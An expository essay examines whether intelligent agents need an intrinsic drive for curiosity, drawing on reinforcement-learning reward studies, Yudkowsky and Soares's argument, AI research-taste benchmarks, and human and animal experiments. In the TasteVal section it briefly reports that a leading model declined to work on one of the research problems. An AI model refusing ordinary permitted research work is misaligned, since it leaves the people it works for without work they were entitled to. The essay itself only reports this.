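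A reward for understanding can take this form too. Lidayan and colleagues point out that a reward for information gain has this form if the agent doesn't discount the future, and the potential is then the agent's certainty. They also converted a reward for prediction error into this form, partly by using the best accuracy the agent had reached so far on a fixed set of events. In a simple world with eight positions and a noisy television, a strong reward for prediction error made the agent watch the television instead of collecting the real reward. With the converted version, the agent found the real reward sooner than it did with no added reward.

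The guarantee doesn't cover every reward for information. In the example with two tests, the agent keeps its reward per bit when it makes its guess, so even a perfect planner would run the useless second test if the reward were above 0.32 per bit. In Chater and Loewenstein's model of the human drive, people also keep the reward, so the drive can permanently change what they pursue.

The guarantee also limits how much such a reward can help. The caterpillar with fixed beliefs looks far ahead, so it would take the repayments into account and stay on the weed. Singh and colleagues make the related objection that the forgetful bird needs to keep exploring all its life, and a reward whose influence disappears can't make it do that. Sorg found that for some agents, even the best potential-based reward is worse than other rewards.

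### What kind of reward wins?

In the experiments with boxes and birds, the researchers chose which rewards to try. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) instead trained a neural network to calculate an agent's reward from everything that had happened in its life. Each agent started with a random policy and learned only from the network's rewards. They then adjusted the network so that later agents would do better at the actual task over their whole lives.

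In one task, an agent had 200 attempts to reach an invisible goal in a set of rooms. The goal stayed in the same place throughout the agent's life but moved between lives. A good reward must therefore lead the agent to places it hasn't visited until it finds the goal, and then straight back to the goal on every later attempt. Zheng and colleagues report that rewards for seeking information emerged when they were useful for the task, although nobody had built such rewards in.

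The learned rewards could also guide new kinds of learners and still worked when actions had different effects, whereas copied policies didn't transfer well. A reward specifies what to aim for, and the agent has to work out how, so a reward takes effect more slowly than a policy but is easier to reuse. This suggests why evolution might pass on a taste for exploring instead of a fixed way of exploring. But each network learned from tasks of a particular kind, so it produced curiosity about things that had been useful in those tasks.

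Other searches found rewards that discouraged learning. Sorg placed an agent in a world where it could eat worms, worth 0.04 each, or use them as bait to catch fish, worth 1 each. The agent easily learned to eat worms but needed about 12,000 steps to learn to fish, because it had to carry a worm to the water without eating it.

When the agent's life lasted between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward made worms very attractive and fish very unpleasant, the opposite of the designer's own preferences. The agent could have learned to fish in that time, but it wouldn't have lived long enough to benefit. From 26,000 steps, the best reward favoured fish. With the designer's preferences as its reward, the agent switched to fishing only when its life lasted at least 40,000 steps. At longer lifespans, it remained about 450 fish behind the agent with the best reward.

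Sorg and colleagues also tested a bird that had to cross a grid with a dark room in the middle. The room covered two squares, and the bird couldn't tell which one it was on. When rewarded only for eating, it kept entering and leaving the room on the same side and ate 0.0138 worms per step. With the best reward, it took the long way round and ate 0.0895, close to the 0.0903 of the best agent that avoided the room.

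That reward had a weight of 0.267 for eating, 0.047 for trying unfamiliar actions and −0.963 for being in places where the bird's predictions kept going wrong. Sorg compares such a penalty to anxiety. A bird strongly attracted to whatever it couldn't predict would have had a reason to stay in the dark room, where its model could never become accurate. The reward with the penalty also worked well in a second world, where a fan blew the bird off course. The bird ate 0.0782 worms per step there, compared with 0.0335 when it was rewarded only for eating and 0.0826 for the best agent.

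These searches show that a limited agent can do better, sometimes by a very large margin, by pursuing something other than its goal. They didn't test whether understanding is the best thing to pursue, because Singh, Sorg and their colleagues didn't include gains in understanding, such as shorter descriptions, among the candidate rewards. The winning reward also varied with the agent's weakness and how long it had to live. A general drive to understand could still be the best choice for an agent with many weaknesses in a varied world, but each experiment involved only a few known weaknesses and one small world or a family of similar ones.

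### How much curiosity?

Even when it is right to reward an agent for gaining information, the best size for that reward varies. *Pragmatic Curiosity* tests this in three simulated monitoring tasks, where an agent chooses where to take measurements before deciding how to respond. A curiosity weight, β, sets how much information gain counts compared with a better response.

In the first task, the agent had to find the source of a leak, but its initial beliefs pointed to the wrong area. The best constant value of β was 0.1. In the second, mistakes mattered more in some places than in others, and the best value was 0, so the agent did best with no curiosity. In the third, the agent had to decide which of several suspected sources to repair on a limited budget. Some of the most damaging sources were weak and seemed unlikely at first, and the best value was 5.

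The paper's schedule for adjusting β as the agent learns was easier to tune than a constant weight. Of the settings tested for the schedule, 44% came within 5% of the best result for the task, compared with 20% of the constant weights. In the first task, the schedule reduced the expected loss faster than any alternative. In the repair task, however, a high constant weight on curiosity did better than the schedule, because the agent had to keep investigating sources that its early beliefs gave it little reason to suspect.

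## Could an agent do as well by pursuing its goals alone?

An added reward for searching helped the simulated birds because they couldn't work out for themselves that searching was useful. A more capable agent might work this out, and then it wouldn't need to enjoy searching.

In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2023) argues that an agent could do as well by pursuing its goals alone. He separates three things that people call curiosity. The first is something people value for its own sake, as part of what makes life fun. The second is a drive that evolved because it led animals to act in useful ways. The third is the useful behaviour itself, such as noticing a surprise and thinking about it until one can explain it. Soares accepts that an agent with difficult goals will probably need the behaviour, but denies that it must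 therefore have the drive or value curiosity.

Soares compares this with survival. A robot can't fetch coffee after a truck has hit it, so a robot that wants to fetch coffee has a reason to reject plans that involve walking in front of trucks, even if it doesn't fear death. Soares doesn't claim that every AI will reason this way, and says some may develop something like a human drive.

### Learning which questions pay off

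In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of the forecasting argument. They agree that knowledge sometimes becomes valuable in ways nobody could foresee, and that this is probably why animals evolved curiosity. But they think an agent can take an interest in discovery without delighting in it.

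Their example is an oddly coloured patch of ground. A passer-by has no reason to think it important, but someone who digs there out of curiosity might find buried treasure. No calculation seems able to replace the drive here. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people can think of such examples only because they already have a sense of which oddities deserve a closer look. A strange squawk from the bathroom makes people very curious, a discoloured patch of ground makes them slightly curious, and they don't wonder at all why their hand is still attached to their wrist in the morning.

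Evolution gave people this sense, but another kind of mind could acquire it by studying past cases in which curiosity turned out to be useful. That mind could form a general idea of "information that is later valuable for non-obvious reasons" and look for more of it.

Such an agent has a much easier forecast to make. It doesn't have to guess what lies under this particular patch, only how often similar patches have been worth digging up. Suppose it has kept records and counts both costs and benefits in hours of work:

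| What the agent investigated | Cases | Cases that paid off | Benefit in each of those | Average benefit per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squawks in the bathroom | 100 | 20 | 30 hours | 6 hours |
| Discoloured patches of ground | 1,000 | 5 | 100 hours | 0.5 hours |

The agent should investigate whenever the average benefit is greater than the time it will take. It will therefore check almost every squawk, but dig up a patch only if it can do so in less than half an hour. Yudkowsky and Soares describe much the same policy. The agent needs only its records, not Howard's formula, so it can follow this policy even if the premise that case-by-case forecasts are too difficult is true.

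Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a learned rule to work better than human curiosity, which is far older than science. For a long time, people were satisfied with the story that an angry Thor threw lightning bolts. Students often find the mathematics of lightning boring, although it is far more useful than the story. Natural selection hasn't had time to make physics as appealing as myths. A mind that kept track of what had been useful could change its interests much sooner.

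Some results from Viteri and colleagues also favour a rule that the agent can check against its goals. In two of their small worlds, an agent can read a hidden bit that determines how the world works. When they rewarded varied actions and unpredictable outcomes, an agent following the best policy based only on its current situation read the bit one time in three. They also tested the reward from Diversity Is All You Need, which encourages an agent to acquire skills that an observer could tell apart. Under the best set of policies for that reward, the agent read the bit at most half the time. An agent whose goal depended on the bit, and which lost nothing by reading it, would read it every time.

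If an agent already has a good rule for choosing what to investigate, adding a drive to understand seems pointless. Yudkowsky and Soares compare adding one to taking a drug that makes opening car doors delightful. The drug wouldn't help anyone buy groceries, and it might leave them opening and closing the door all day. They also point out that a chess player can protect pawns when doing so helps win the game, without becoming attached to them.

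The chess comparison depends on how much the player already knows. An extra reward for capturing the queen can help a beginner program. After millions of complete games, the program has learned from their outcomes when the queen is worth taking, and the extra reward can only make its play worse. People can't learn which subjects are worth studying in the same way, because they would have to live millions of lives and compare the results.

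### Who needs to be curious?

In a comment under Soares's post, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that curiosity is useful only to certain agents in certain environments. As with learning in general, the environment must be neither too constant nor too unpredictable. The agent must be able to act on what it learns, which Branwen suggests is why plants are never curious. It also needs a memory and a life long enough for learning to be worthwhile. Branwen thinks curiosity won't develop if any of these conditions is missing.

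Each generation of animals also has to learn from scratch. A kitten plays at pouncing because it can't inherit an adult cat's skill, and an adult that was still learning to pounce would starve. A robot cat could start with a copy of an experienced robot's trained network and adjust to its own body within minutes. Robot cats could also pool all their experience, whereas people can pass on only what they can put into words or demonstrate.

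When agents share experience in this way, the group can explore without any of its members being curious. One method is Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one possible world at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts as if it were certainly the real one. Imagine 100 caterpillars on weeds near bushes of the same unfamiliar kind, which have a 10% chance of being rich in food. On average, ten will act as if the bushes are certainly rich and set off, while the rest will act as if they are certainly barren and stay put. If the ten find food and the others learn of it, all 100 can move. Branwen likens such agents to fanatics, because each acts on its own theory until it succeeds or dies, and the others learn from the result.

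This is a good reason to doubt that every capable agent needs a drive of its own, but somebody still has to try things without knowing the result. Branwen suggests, for example, that AI systems could learn from the enormous amount of video of people performing idiotic stunts. The AI would then benefit from exploration that those people did, perhaps out of curiosity, but it could learn this way only about things that somebody had already tried.

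### A beginner has no record

Another commenter under Soares's post agrees that a superintelligent agent could produce curious behaviour by planning, but asks, "how do you get there?" On this view, a drive gives a young learner something to improve at long before it can achieve any of its goals. Unlike the agent that studies past cases, a beginner doesn't have any to study yet.

Suppose a beginner is exploring the same ground, where one patch in 200 hides something worth 100 hours and each patch takes twenty minutes to dig up. Digging is worthwhile because the average benefit is thirty minutes per patch, which is more than the time it takes. But the chance that the first fifty patches contain nothing is (199/200)⁵⁰, or about 78%. A beginner that relies on its own results will probably conclude that digging is useless, stop, and never find out it was wrong. It would have to dig up about 460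 patches to have a 90% chance of finding anything. A beginner that enjoyed digging would be more likely to continue long enough to build a useful record.

A purely goal-directed agent can avoid this trap if it starts with a sensible expectation. Suppose it starts as if it had already seen one find in 200 digs. After fifty failures, it will estimate the chance at one in 250, which still gives an average benefit of twenty-four minutes, so it will keep digging. The agent has to get this expectation from somewhere, such as parents and books for a child, or text that people have written for an AI.

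Evolution could also have given animals an inborn belief that odd things are often worth a look, which would lead to much the same behavior as an inborn pleasure in looking. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that natural selection changes tastes more easily than knowledge, which suggests that animals are more likely to have the pleasure than the belief. An engineer who can load a new agent with the records of older ones doesn't face this difficulty in passing on knowledge.

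A drive might therefore be necessary early on and dispensable later. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI that starts with a basic drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation once it can, and that an AI rewarded early in training for exploring at random might develop its own instincts about information. Their main claim is that a capable mind without human curiosity would not want to acquire it. That could be true even if every capable mind was curious early in its development.

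A long record doesn't solve every problem either, because the agent must also know which of its inquiries were useful. This is easy when digging for treasure, since the digger sees what turns up. It is much harder when someone reads a history of Venice at twenty and it helps them see through a bad business proposal at forty-five. They may remember the good decision but not connect it to the book. They will then record no benefit from reading history, and a rule based on such records will make them read too little. A general rule can therefore have the same bias as case-by-case forecasts, especially for the kind of knowledge whose value is hardest to foresee.

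### What still divides the two sides?

Wojtowicz, Chater and Loewenstein want to replace case-by-case forecasts with a reward for understanding, while Yudkowsky and Soares want to replace them with a learned rule. The difficulty of forecasting is an equally good reason for either shortcut, so the choice between them depends on how they differ once an agent has them.

An agent with a drive to understand values understanding for itself, so it will keep seeking it even when no other goal depends on it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence without this drive, which wants only to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to make it from. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe, never the same one twice. When further improvements became negligible, it would choose the best recipe and make nothing else until the end of time.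 An observer might think it extremely curious for the first million years, and would see that it lacked the drive only when it stopped trying new recipes.

Whether it is a fault for an agent to stop inquiring depends on what one wants from it. If the only goal is cheesecake, stopping is ideal. But people value finding things out, so a life without curiosity would be worse for them even if it achieved all their other goals. Soares calls this kind of curiosity fun, and its value doesn't depend on how well it serves other goals.

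A learned rule also changes faster than an inherited drive, which helps when the world changes, as it did when physics became more useful than stories about Thor. But an agent that revises its rule quickly will also react to chance. An experienced digger that gave too much weight to recent results could be as discouraged by the fifty empty patches as a beginner. When the benefits are rare and large, it may help to have a motive that survives a run of failures. A careful agent could achieve the same thing by revising its rule slowly, but it would lose some of its speed in adapting to real changes.

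Finally, a purely goal-directed agent drops an inquiry once it stops serving the agent's goals. It will give up crosswords as soon as it has learned whatever it can from them, while a person with a drive to understand may do them for life. But it is hard to tell when an inquiry has stopped being useful. If the benefits of a subject typically arrive after twenty years, then after ten years a promising subject and a useless one will have the same record. An agent that waits for evidence will drop both or keep both, and it can't decide which to do from its goals alone.

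### Agents that learned to explore for reward

Two of Branwen's conditions, memory and a lasting environment, are easy to add or remove in an experiment. Rentschler and Roberts (2025) did this in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* with agents that received no reward for exploring.

In the main task, an agent chose repeatedly among three slot machines, each with its own fixed chance of paying out. After each round, new machines could replace all three. The researchers varied the probability of replacement so that the same machines lasted for 30, 10, 3 or 1 rounds on average. The agent was a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B. The researchers used meta-learning, training it on many different sets of machines to estimate the value of each choice from a record of recent choices and results.

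Rentschler and Roberts compared the agent with Thompson sampling and with a simpler method called epsilon-greedy, which usually picks the machine that has paid best so far but occasionally picks one at random. They scaled the scores so that random choices earn 0 and always choosing the best machine earns 1:

| Average rounds with the same machines | Trained agent | Thompson sampling | Epsilon-greedy |
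|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.614 | 0.499 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.339 | 0.354 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.092 | 0.147 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.066 | −0.083 |

The agent did better than both standard methods when the machines lasted. The comparison isn't quite fair, because training had adapted the agent to the machines' typical lifetime, while the standard methods aim for good results in the very long run. The scores in the last row are near zero because the machines change after every round. Nothing the agent learns about them can help it later, so it has no reason to explore.

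The agent's score also depended on the length of its memory. It scored 0.704 when it could see the last 1,024 tokens (the small units in which a language model reads its record), 0.792 with 256, 0.547 with 64 and −0.052 with 32. In a second task, the agent had to cross a frozen lake full of holes to reach a goal, and it earned more for arriving sooner. Each attempt took many steps, so the agent needed a longer memory. Its score fell from 0.670 with 1,024 tokens to 0.120 with 256.

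Rentschler and Roberts had also expected that the agent would need to value future rounds. To test this, they trained a version that valued only the current round's reward. It did about as well as the original on the slot machines, although such an agent has no reason to gather information for later. They suggest that the model's estimates vary in a way that resembles random sampling while it has little experience, which produces something close to Thompson sampling. They haven't established this theoretically. If they are right, some of the exploration was a fortunate side effect of the network, not something the agent did to gain more reward later. The frozen lake is better evidence for exploring with a purpose, since the agent that valued only the current attempt scored 0.408 there, compared with 0.670 for the one that also valued later attempts.

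The experiment supports Yudkowsky and Soares on one important point, that an agent can learn from a record that exploring leads to better results, and then explore without being rewarded for it. But it doesn't answer the objection about beginners, because the agent didn't do the exploring that produced the record. The researchers generated all the training data by choosing actions at random, so every option was tried, however poor it looked. They also filled the agent's memory with the results of random actions before each test.

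Random actions are an adequate substitute for curiosity when an agent is choosing among three slot machines or crossing a small frozen lake, but they work badly when a discovery depends on a long series of correct choices. If a lock opens only after twenty correct moves in a row, with four options for each, random attempts will succeed about once in 1.1 trillion (4²⁰) tries. Even on the frozen lake, the trained agent sometimes walked into walls repeatedly, never found the goal, or stopped exploring after reaching a goal early by luck.

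### Choosing experiments for a set goal

AI systems now choose experiments in real research, which is a much harder test of whether an agent can forecast the value of an inquiry. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 language models with human experts on eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data for a language model. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI, the same one in every case, wrote the code and ran the experiments. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a powerful graphics processor. The 24 experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two assigned to each problem, and the models were measured against the best human attempt on each.

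The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Roughly speaking, it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. Its attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The model declined to work on one of the problems, but its result was almost the same when Jaffe and Sherburn compared everyone on the other seven.

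They also tested forecasting directly, by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description of each one and the results of earlier experiments in the same series. The baseline forecast repeated the last score. Even the best possible forecaster would make some errors, because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time. Models have closed about half the gap between the baseline and the best possible forecaster. An agent that can predict a result can skip the experiment and use its computing time on questions that are still open.

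These results strongly support the view that a capable agent can judge which inquiries will serve its goals. They count against any version of the forecasting argument in which useful forecasts are impossible in general. But the problems lacked most of what makes the benefits of learning hard to predict. The goal never changed, scoring an attempt typically took less than ten minutes, and knowledge counted only if it helped within 40 hours of computing.

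To make four of the problems less tidy, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores and the scoring method. The efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With only four problems, the drop isn't statistically significant, and the experts always had scores to work with. In nearly every attempt, the models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data that it guessed would resemble the hidden test. Building a test is a sensible way to pursue a goal that one can't measure directly, but it requires some idea of what the goal is.

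TasteVal also doesn't show that the models managed without a drive to understand, because it measures how well they choose experiments, not why. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that language models may have come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. The models had also learned from a vast amount of human writing, much of it by people who enjoyed finding things out, so they already had a record to draw on.

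Someone must also choose the problem, which the researchers did in TasteVal. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics, each with a question and a way to answer it. Graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of well-known papers by the political economist Jim Snyder, without knowing which were which. Most leading models released in 2026 beat Snyder's papers on study design, but they mostly lost on how much the answer would teach.

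Other tests of judgement about research ideas gave similar results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for research on AI safety. Fable 5, one of the strongest models, preferred the same proposal as experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *TASTE* estimates that human researchers would agree 77% of the time. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the published work but fell far behind on the specific approaches.

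All of these comparisons treat human choices as the standard, so they can't show whose questions will turn out to be more valuable. Hall and Myers found that their human graders didn't consistently agree about which questions were better. This is a problem for an agent trying to learn from past cases which questions are worth asking. It can learn to design good experiments from thousands of quick, clear results, but the results of choosing a good question may take decades to appear, and in the meantime the experts it might learn from disagree.

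## Do people and animals seek understanding for its own sake, and does it serve them?

People and animals can't copy one another's experience as software can, so they are the most likely to need a drive to make sense of things. Experiments can test whether they seek knowledge they can't use, whether their brains treat it as a reward, and whether their curiosity leads them to knowledge that later proves useful. The forecasting argument depends on the last of these, because a taste for useless facts shows that curiosity exists but not that it makes up for poor forecasts.

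### Paying for useless knowledge

Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, gave 40 people a series of lotteries, each with an even chance of winning 20 cents or nothing. While they waited for each result, they watched five cards turn over one at a time. They could choose a set that revealed the result, with mostly black cards for a win and mostly red for a loss, or a similar set that didn't. The informative cards cost between 0 and 5 cents, which came out of the prize if they won. Everyone knew the choice couldn't change the result, which they would see within about eighteen seconds anyway.

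People chose the informative set of cards in 44% of trials, including those in which it was free, and gave up 2.9% of the winnings available to them. A second group of 40 gave up 2.8%. Someone who cared only about money would never pay for the cards.

Their preference stayed steady through all seven blocks of the experiment, which slightly supports the idea that information is a primary reinforcer. Coins lose their appeal to a child once they stop buying sweets. If people liked information only because it had been useful in the past, they might similarly lose interest as the useless results piled up. But one session is very short compared with a lifetime in which information has often been useful.

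Bennett and colleagues explained the choices best by assuming that people dislike being uncertain for long. This assumption fitted the choices of 37 of the first 40 people better than the assumption that they cared only about money. People in the second group were also less willing to choose the informative cards when the cards turned over slowly, which left them in doubt for longer.

Because giving up a few cents is a small sacrifice, *When knowledge hurts* (Bode, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people would accept pain for information. The 40 participants saw the two amounts they might win on a coin toss, but not which side of the coin stood for which amount. To find out what they had won, they had to accept a burst of heat on the forearm. The researchers set the heat to match each person's own ratings of low, moderate and high pain, with high pain averaging 45.8°C. Participants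 received their winnings even if they refused the pain, and refusing didn't shorten the trial. They still accepted high pain in nearly half of the trials, and accepted pain more often when the amounts were larger or further apart.

People who scored higher for anxiety were more willing to accept a low level of pain to learn the answer, but scores on a curiosity questionnaire didn't predict choices. With only 40 participants, a weak link between curiosity and choices could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, the result suggests that some participants wanted relief from uncertainty more than they wanted knowledge.

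Animals make similar choices. Bode and colleagues cite experiments in which monkeys preferred to find out early how much water they were about to get, and gave up some of that water to do so. Starlings and pigeons also seek early information they can't use. The preference therefore doesn't depend on language or schooling.

The lotteries are good evidence that people and animals dislike uncertainty about things that affect them, but weaker evidence for a drive to make sense of the world, because learning how a coin landed isn't the same as understanding how coins work.

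Experiments with trivia questions come a little closer to testing whether people seek understanding for its own sake. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2009), in *The Wick in the Candle of Learning*, asked 30 students to guess the answers to 50 questions and rate how curious they were about each. Ten of the students had 25 tokens to spend on answers, so every answer they bought meant going without another. The other 20 had to wait 5 to 25 seconds for an answer, without knowing how long, and could give up at any point. Students in both groups were more willing to spend tokens or time on an answer when they were more curious about it, and the link was clear for 28 of the 30 students individually.

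In their first experiment, which used the same kind of questions, Kang and colleagues found that people were most curious when they were about 50% sure of their guess, and less curious when they had no idea or felt certain. This fits Loewenstein's view that people become curious when they notice a gap in what they know, because someone who knows nothing about a subject may not notice the gap.

A drive to make sense of things should be easiest to see when people meet something baffling. Jonušaitė, Perez and colleagues (2024), in *Ad Hoc Theories*, showed 40 people fourteen short cartoons of aliens doing obscure things with strange objects, and asked what was going on in each. The participants then did an unrelated task, watched the cartoons again and wrote new accounts. Of these new accounts, 46% were in general terms, up from 36% the first time. But the participants were no more likely to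 explain what they saw, mention causes or make judgements about it.

Another 40 people discussed the cartoons online in groups of four before watching them again. The share of their accounts that were explanatory rose from 36% to 44%. The shift from description towards explanation was largest in a third experiment, where each group member had seen only some of the scenes.

These results count somewhat against the idea that people have a strong desire for explanations. Looking at something puzzling a second time did little to make people explain it, while having to compare notes with others did more. But the experiment measured what people wrote, not how much they wanted an explanation, and a paid volunteer may describe a scene and move on. The results fit Chater and Loewenstein's view that making sense of things isn't always automatic, but they don't show how often people will make the effort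 on their own.

### Curiosity and reward in the brain

Kang and colleagues also scanned the brains of 19 students while they read 40 trivia questions. When the students were more curious, the left caudate was more active. This region deep in the brain is active when people expect a reward. The scans showed no such effect in the nucleus accumbens, another deep region that other researchers have linked to the expectation of money.

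Activity in the striatum doesn't prove that someone expects a reward, since attention, holding something in memory or preparing to move can also cause it. Kang and colleagues ran the experiment with tokens and waiting times for this reason. People's willingness to spend tokens or wait for answers is better evidence than the scans that they find answers rewarding. The scans are evidence that curiosity may involve some of the same brain machinery as other rewards.

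Brain scans suggest that curiosity is also partly unpleasant. In *Neural mechanisms underlying the induction and relief of perceptual curiosity*, Jepma, Verdonschot and colleagues (2012) scanned 19 people as they looked at blurred pictures of everyday objects. A clear picture of the same object followed half of the blurred pictures, and a clear picture of a different object followed the rest. Blurred pictures increased activity in the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, two areas that also respond to pain, errors and disgust. When a clear picture showed what the blurred object was, activity rose in the striatum.

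This matches the proposed drive, with discomfort at a gap in understanding and pleasure when it closes. But while people were still waiting for the answer, Kang and colleagues found signs of reward, and Jepma and colleagues found signs of discomfort. One possible reason is that the students in the trivia experiment always got the answer, whereas people in the other experiment never learned what half of the blurred pictures showed. Curiosity may be more pleasant when the answer is certain to come and more uncomfortable when it isn't.

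Later brain scans give mixed evidence on how much curiosity has in common with other rewards. In *The effect of intrinsic and extrinsic motivation on memory formation* (2020), the prospect of money increased activity in areas rich in dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, while people read trivia questions. Curiosity instead increased activity in parts of the temporal and parietal lobes. *Broad brain networks support curiosity-motivated incidental learning of naturalistic dynamic stimuli* (2024), which used magic tricks, found no sign that curiosity and money shared activity in the circuit that connects the hippocampus, a memory area, with the dopamine-producing midbrain. But *Neural responses to state curiosity in young children* (2026) cites work in which both curiosity and hunger activated the nucleus accumbens as people decided whether to satisfy them.

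Bode and colleagues cite experiments that recorded from single cells, a more precise method than scanning. Dopamine neurons in monkeys' midbrains signalled both how much reward and how much information the animals expected. But the information was about water rewards, so these cells may respond to news about rewards more than to knowledge in general.

None of this can show that understanding is a primary reinforcer. Kang and colleagues call information an unconditioned reward in one place and a secondary reinforcer in another. The caudate responds to both kinds of reward, including money and winning an auction, so its activity can't show which kind information is. To find out, we would need evidence of where the reward comes from, such as whether very young animals will work for information before they could have learned that it leads to food.

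### What do people choose to learn?

A drive to understand is useful only if it leads people to things they can understand. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) tested whether it does by having 382 people play a game with four families of cartoon monsters. On each turn, a player chose a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked and learned whether the guess was right.

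In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined what they ate. Monsters in the next family also differed in a second feature, which didn't affect what they ate. In the hardest learnable family, what they ate depended on a combination of two features. The fourth family's preferences were random. After fifteen turns with each family, players had 250 turns to spend as they liked, and they received a dollar however well they did. The researchers told about half of the players to learn as much as possible and warned them of a test. The rest had no goal except to complete their turns.

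| Family | Share of turns with no test | Share of turns with a test |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 33.0% | 20.6% |
| One irrelevant feature | 21.4% | 19.3% |
| Hardest learnable | 22.2% | 23.2% |
| Random | 23.4% | 36.9% |

Even with no test to prepare for, 52 of 186 players (28%) mastered all three learnable families, compared with 88 of 196 (45%) in the group with a test. These percentages are calculated from the paper's counts and differ from those in its text. A goal therefore helped people learn more, but it also led them to spend over a third of their turns on the one family that nobody could learn, presumably because they thought their poor results meant they needed more practice.

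Ten and colleagues then looked at what guided each player's choices. They measured how often a player had recently been right about a family and how much the player's guesses had improved over the last fifteen turns with that family (learning progress). For more than 70% of players, a model that used both measures explained their choices better than a model that used only one. Learning progress had about as much influence in the group without a test as in the group with one, so people didn't need a goal to be sensitive to it.

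Following their learning progress also seemed to keep players from wasting time. Of those who mainly did so, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly chose whatever they were getting wrong. The second group increasingly chose the random family after about 80 turns.

How they chose may not fully explain that difference. Someone who is good at spotting rules will make progress on the hardest learnable family, and will then seem to be choosing it because they are improving. To separate skill from strategy, researchers would have to steer some players towards families where they were improving and others towards families where they were failing, and compare how much each group learned.

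Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, where people could move freely between environments with different sequences to learn. People tended to stay where they were making progress. When they left, they were drawn both to environments where they expected to learn more and to ones that looked new.

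People don't choose what to explore only by how much progress they are making. In *The effects of task difficulty, novelty and the size of the search space on intrinsically motivated exploration* (2014), volunteers who could choose among games of varying difficulty gradually moved from easy ones to harder ones, but they also tried the hardest games, even when these were far beyond their abilities. This may have been a reasonable way to find out what was available, although an agent that cared only about immediate improvement wouldn't have done it.

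### Which reward makes an artificial fly behave like a real one?

In a 2023 experiment, researchers recorded fruit flies that had no task. The flies walked on a small floating ball in the dark with their heads held still. Activity in one brain region predicted whether a fly would turn left or right about 8 to 15 seconds later.

Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, used these recordings to compare 20 intrinsic rewards. They trained simulated flies with realistic bodies. Every tenth of a second, a fly chose one of seven actions, such as walking forward, turning or grooming. Each fly learned only from one of the 20 rewards, over 50 million choices in arenas with obstacles and smells. The researchers then put it on a virtual ball in the dark and compared it with nine real flies.

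The best overall match came from Diversity Is All You Need, the reward for acquiring skills that an observer could tell apart. Never Give Up, one of seven curiosity methods in the comparison, came closest to the real flies in how well its internal activity predicted turns. The figures below show how accurately the researchers could predict a turn 8 to 15 seconds ahead, where guessing would be right half the time:

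| Fly | Predicted from internal activity | Predicted from earlier movement |
|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| Diversity Is All You Need | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| Never Give Up | 65.4% | 66.3% |

In real flies, internal activity was about 1.1 times as good a guide as movement. The same was true of artificial flies given the reward for distinct skills, but in those given the Never Give Up reward, internal activity was no better a guide than movement. The artificial flies given the reward for distinct skills also varied about as much as real flies in how strongly they favoured left or right turns. Nine of the 20 rewards produced flies that never turned or turned in only one direction.

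This is only weak evidence against curiosity as an explanation of what animals do when left alone. A fly that can't see or smell anything has very little to learn, so walking in the dark is a poor test of a drive to understand. There were also only nine real flies, and the artificial ones could do little except walk.

Kutscher and colleagues suggest that each fly may keep to one style of exploring because its brain is small, while flies with different styles cover more ground between them. Branwen similarly points out that a group can explore well even if its members aren't curious. Behaving like a fly also doesn't necessarily mean gathering useful knowledge, and the same reward did poorly at that in one of Viteri and colleagues' small worlds.

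### A drive or a label?

Robert White's idea of an urge towards competence became standard in psychology, which now has a long list of similar needs and motives. *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior* (Murayama and Jach, 2025) argues that such motives don't explain much. Saying that people explore because they need to feel competent names a cause without explaining what it is or how it works. It also encourages researchers to stop looking for an explanation. Murayama and Jach call this the black-box problem.

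They think comparing the need for competence with hunger makes the problem worse. Researchers could link hunger to a shortage of food in the body, but nobody has found a simple bodily state behind the need for competence. Without one, it is hard to tell that need apart from other motives. The same objection applies to a drive for sense-making, because White's competence, curiosity and an appetite for insight are all used to explain some of the same behaviour.

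Murayama and Jach prefer to describe the process that produces the behaviour. In their main example, a person notices a gap in what they know and estimates how rewarding it would be to fill it. If the estimate is high enough, the person looks for the answer. Finding it feels good, which makes that sort of information more attractive next time. The new knowledge also reveals further gaps, so someone who looks up why a local railway line closed may still be reading about railways years later.

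An observer would say this person had a need for competence or a lasting interest in trains. But neither appears as a separate part of the process. On this view, people see a regular pattern in what they do and feel and call it a motive.

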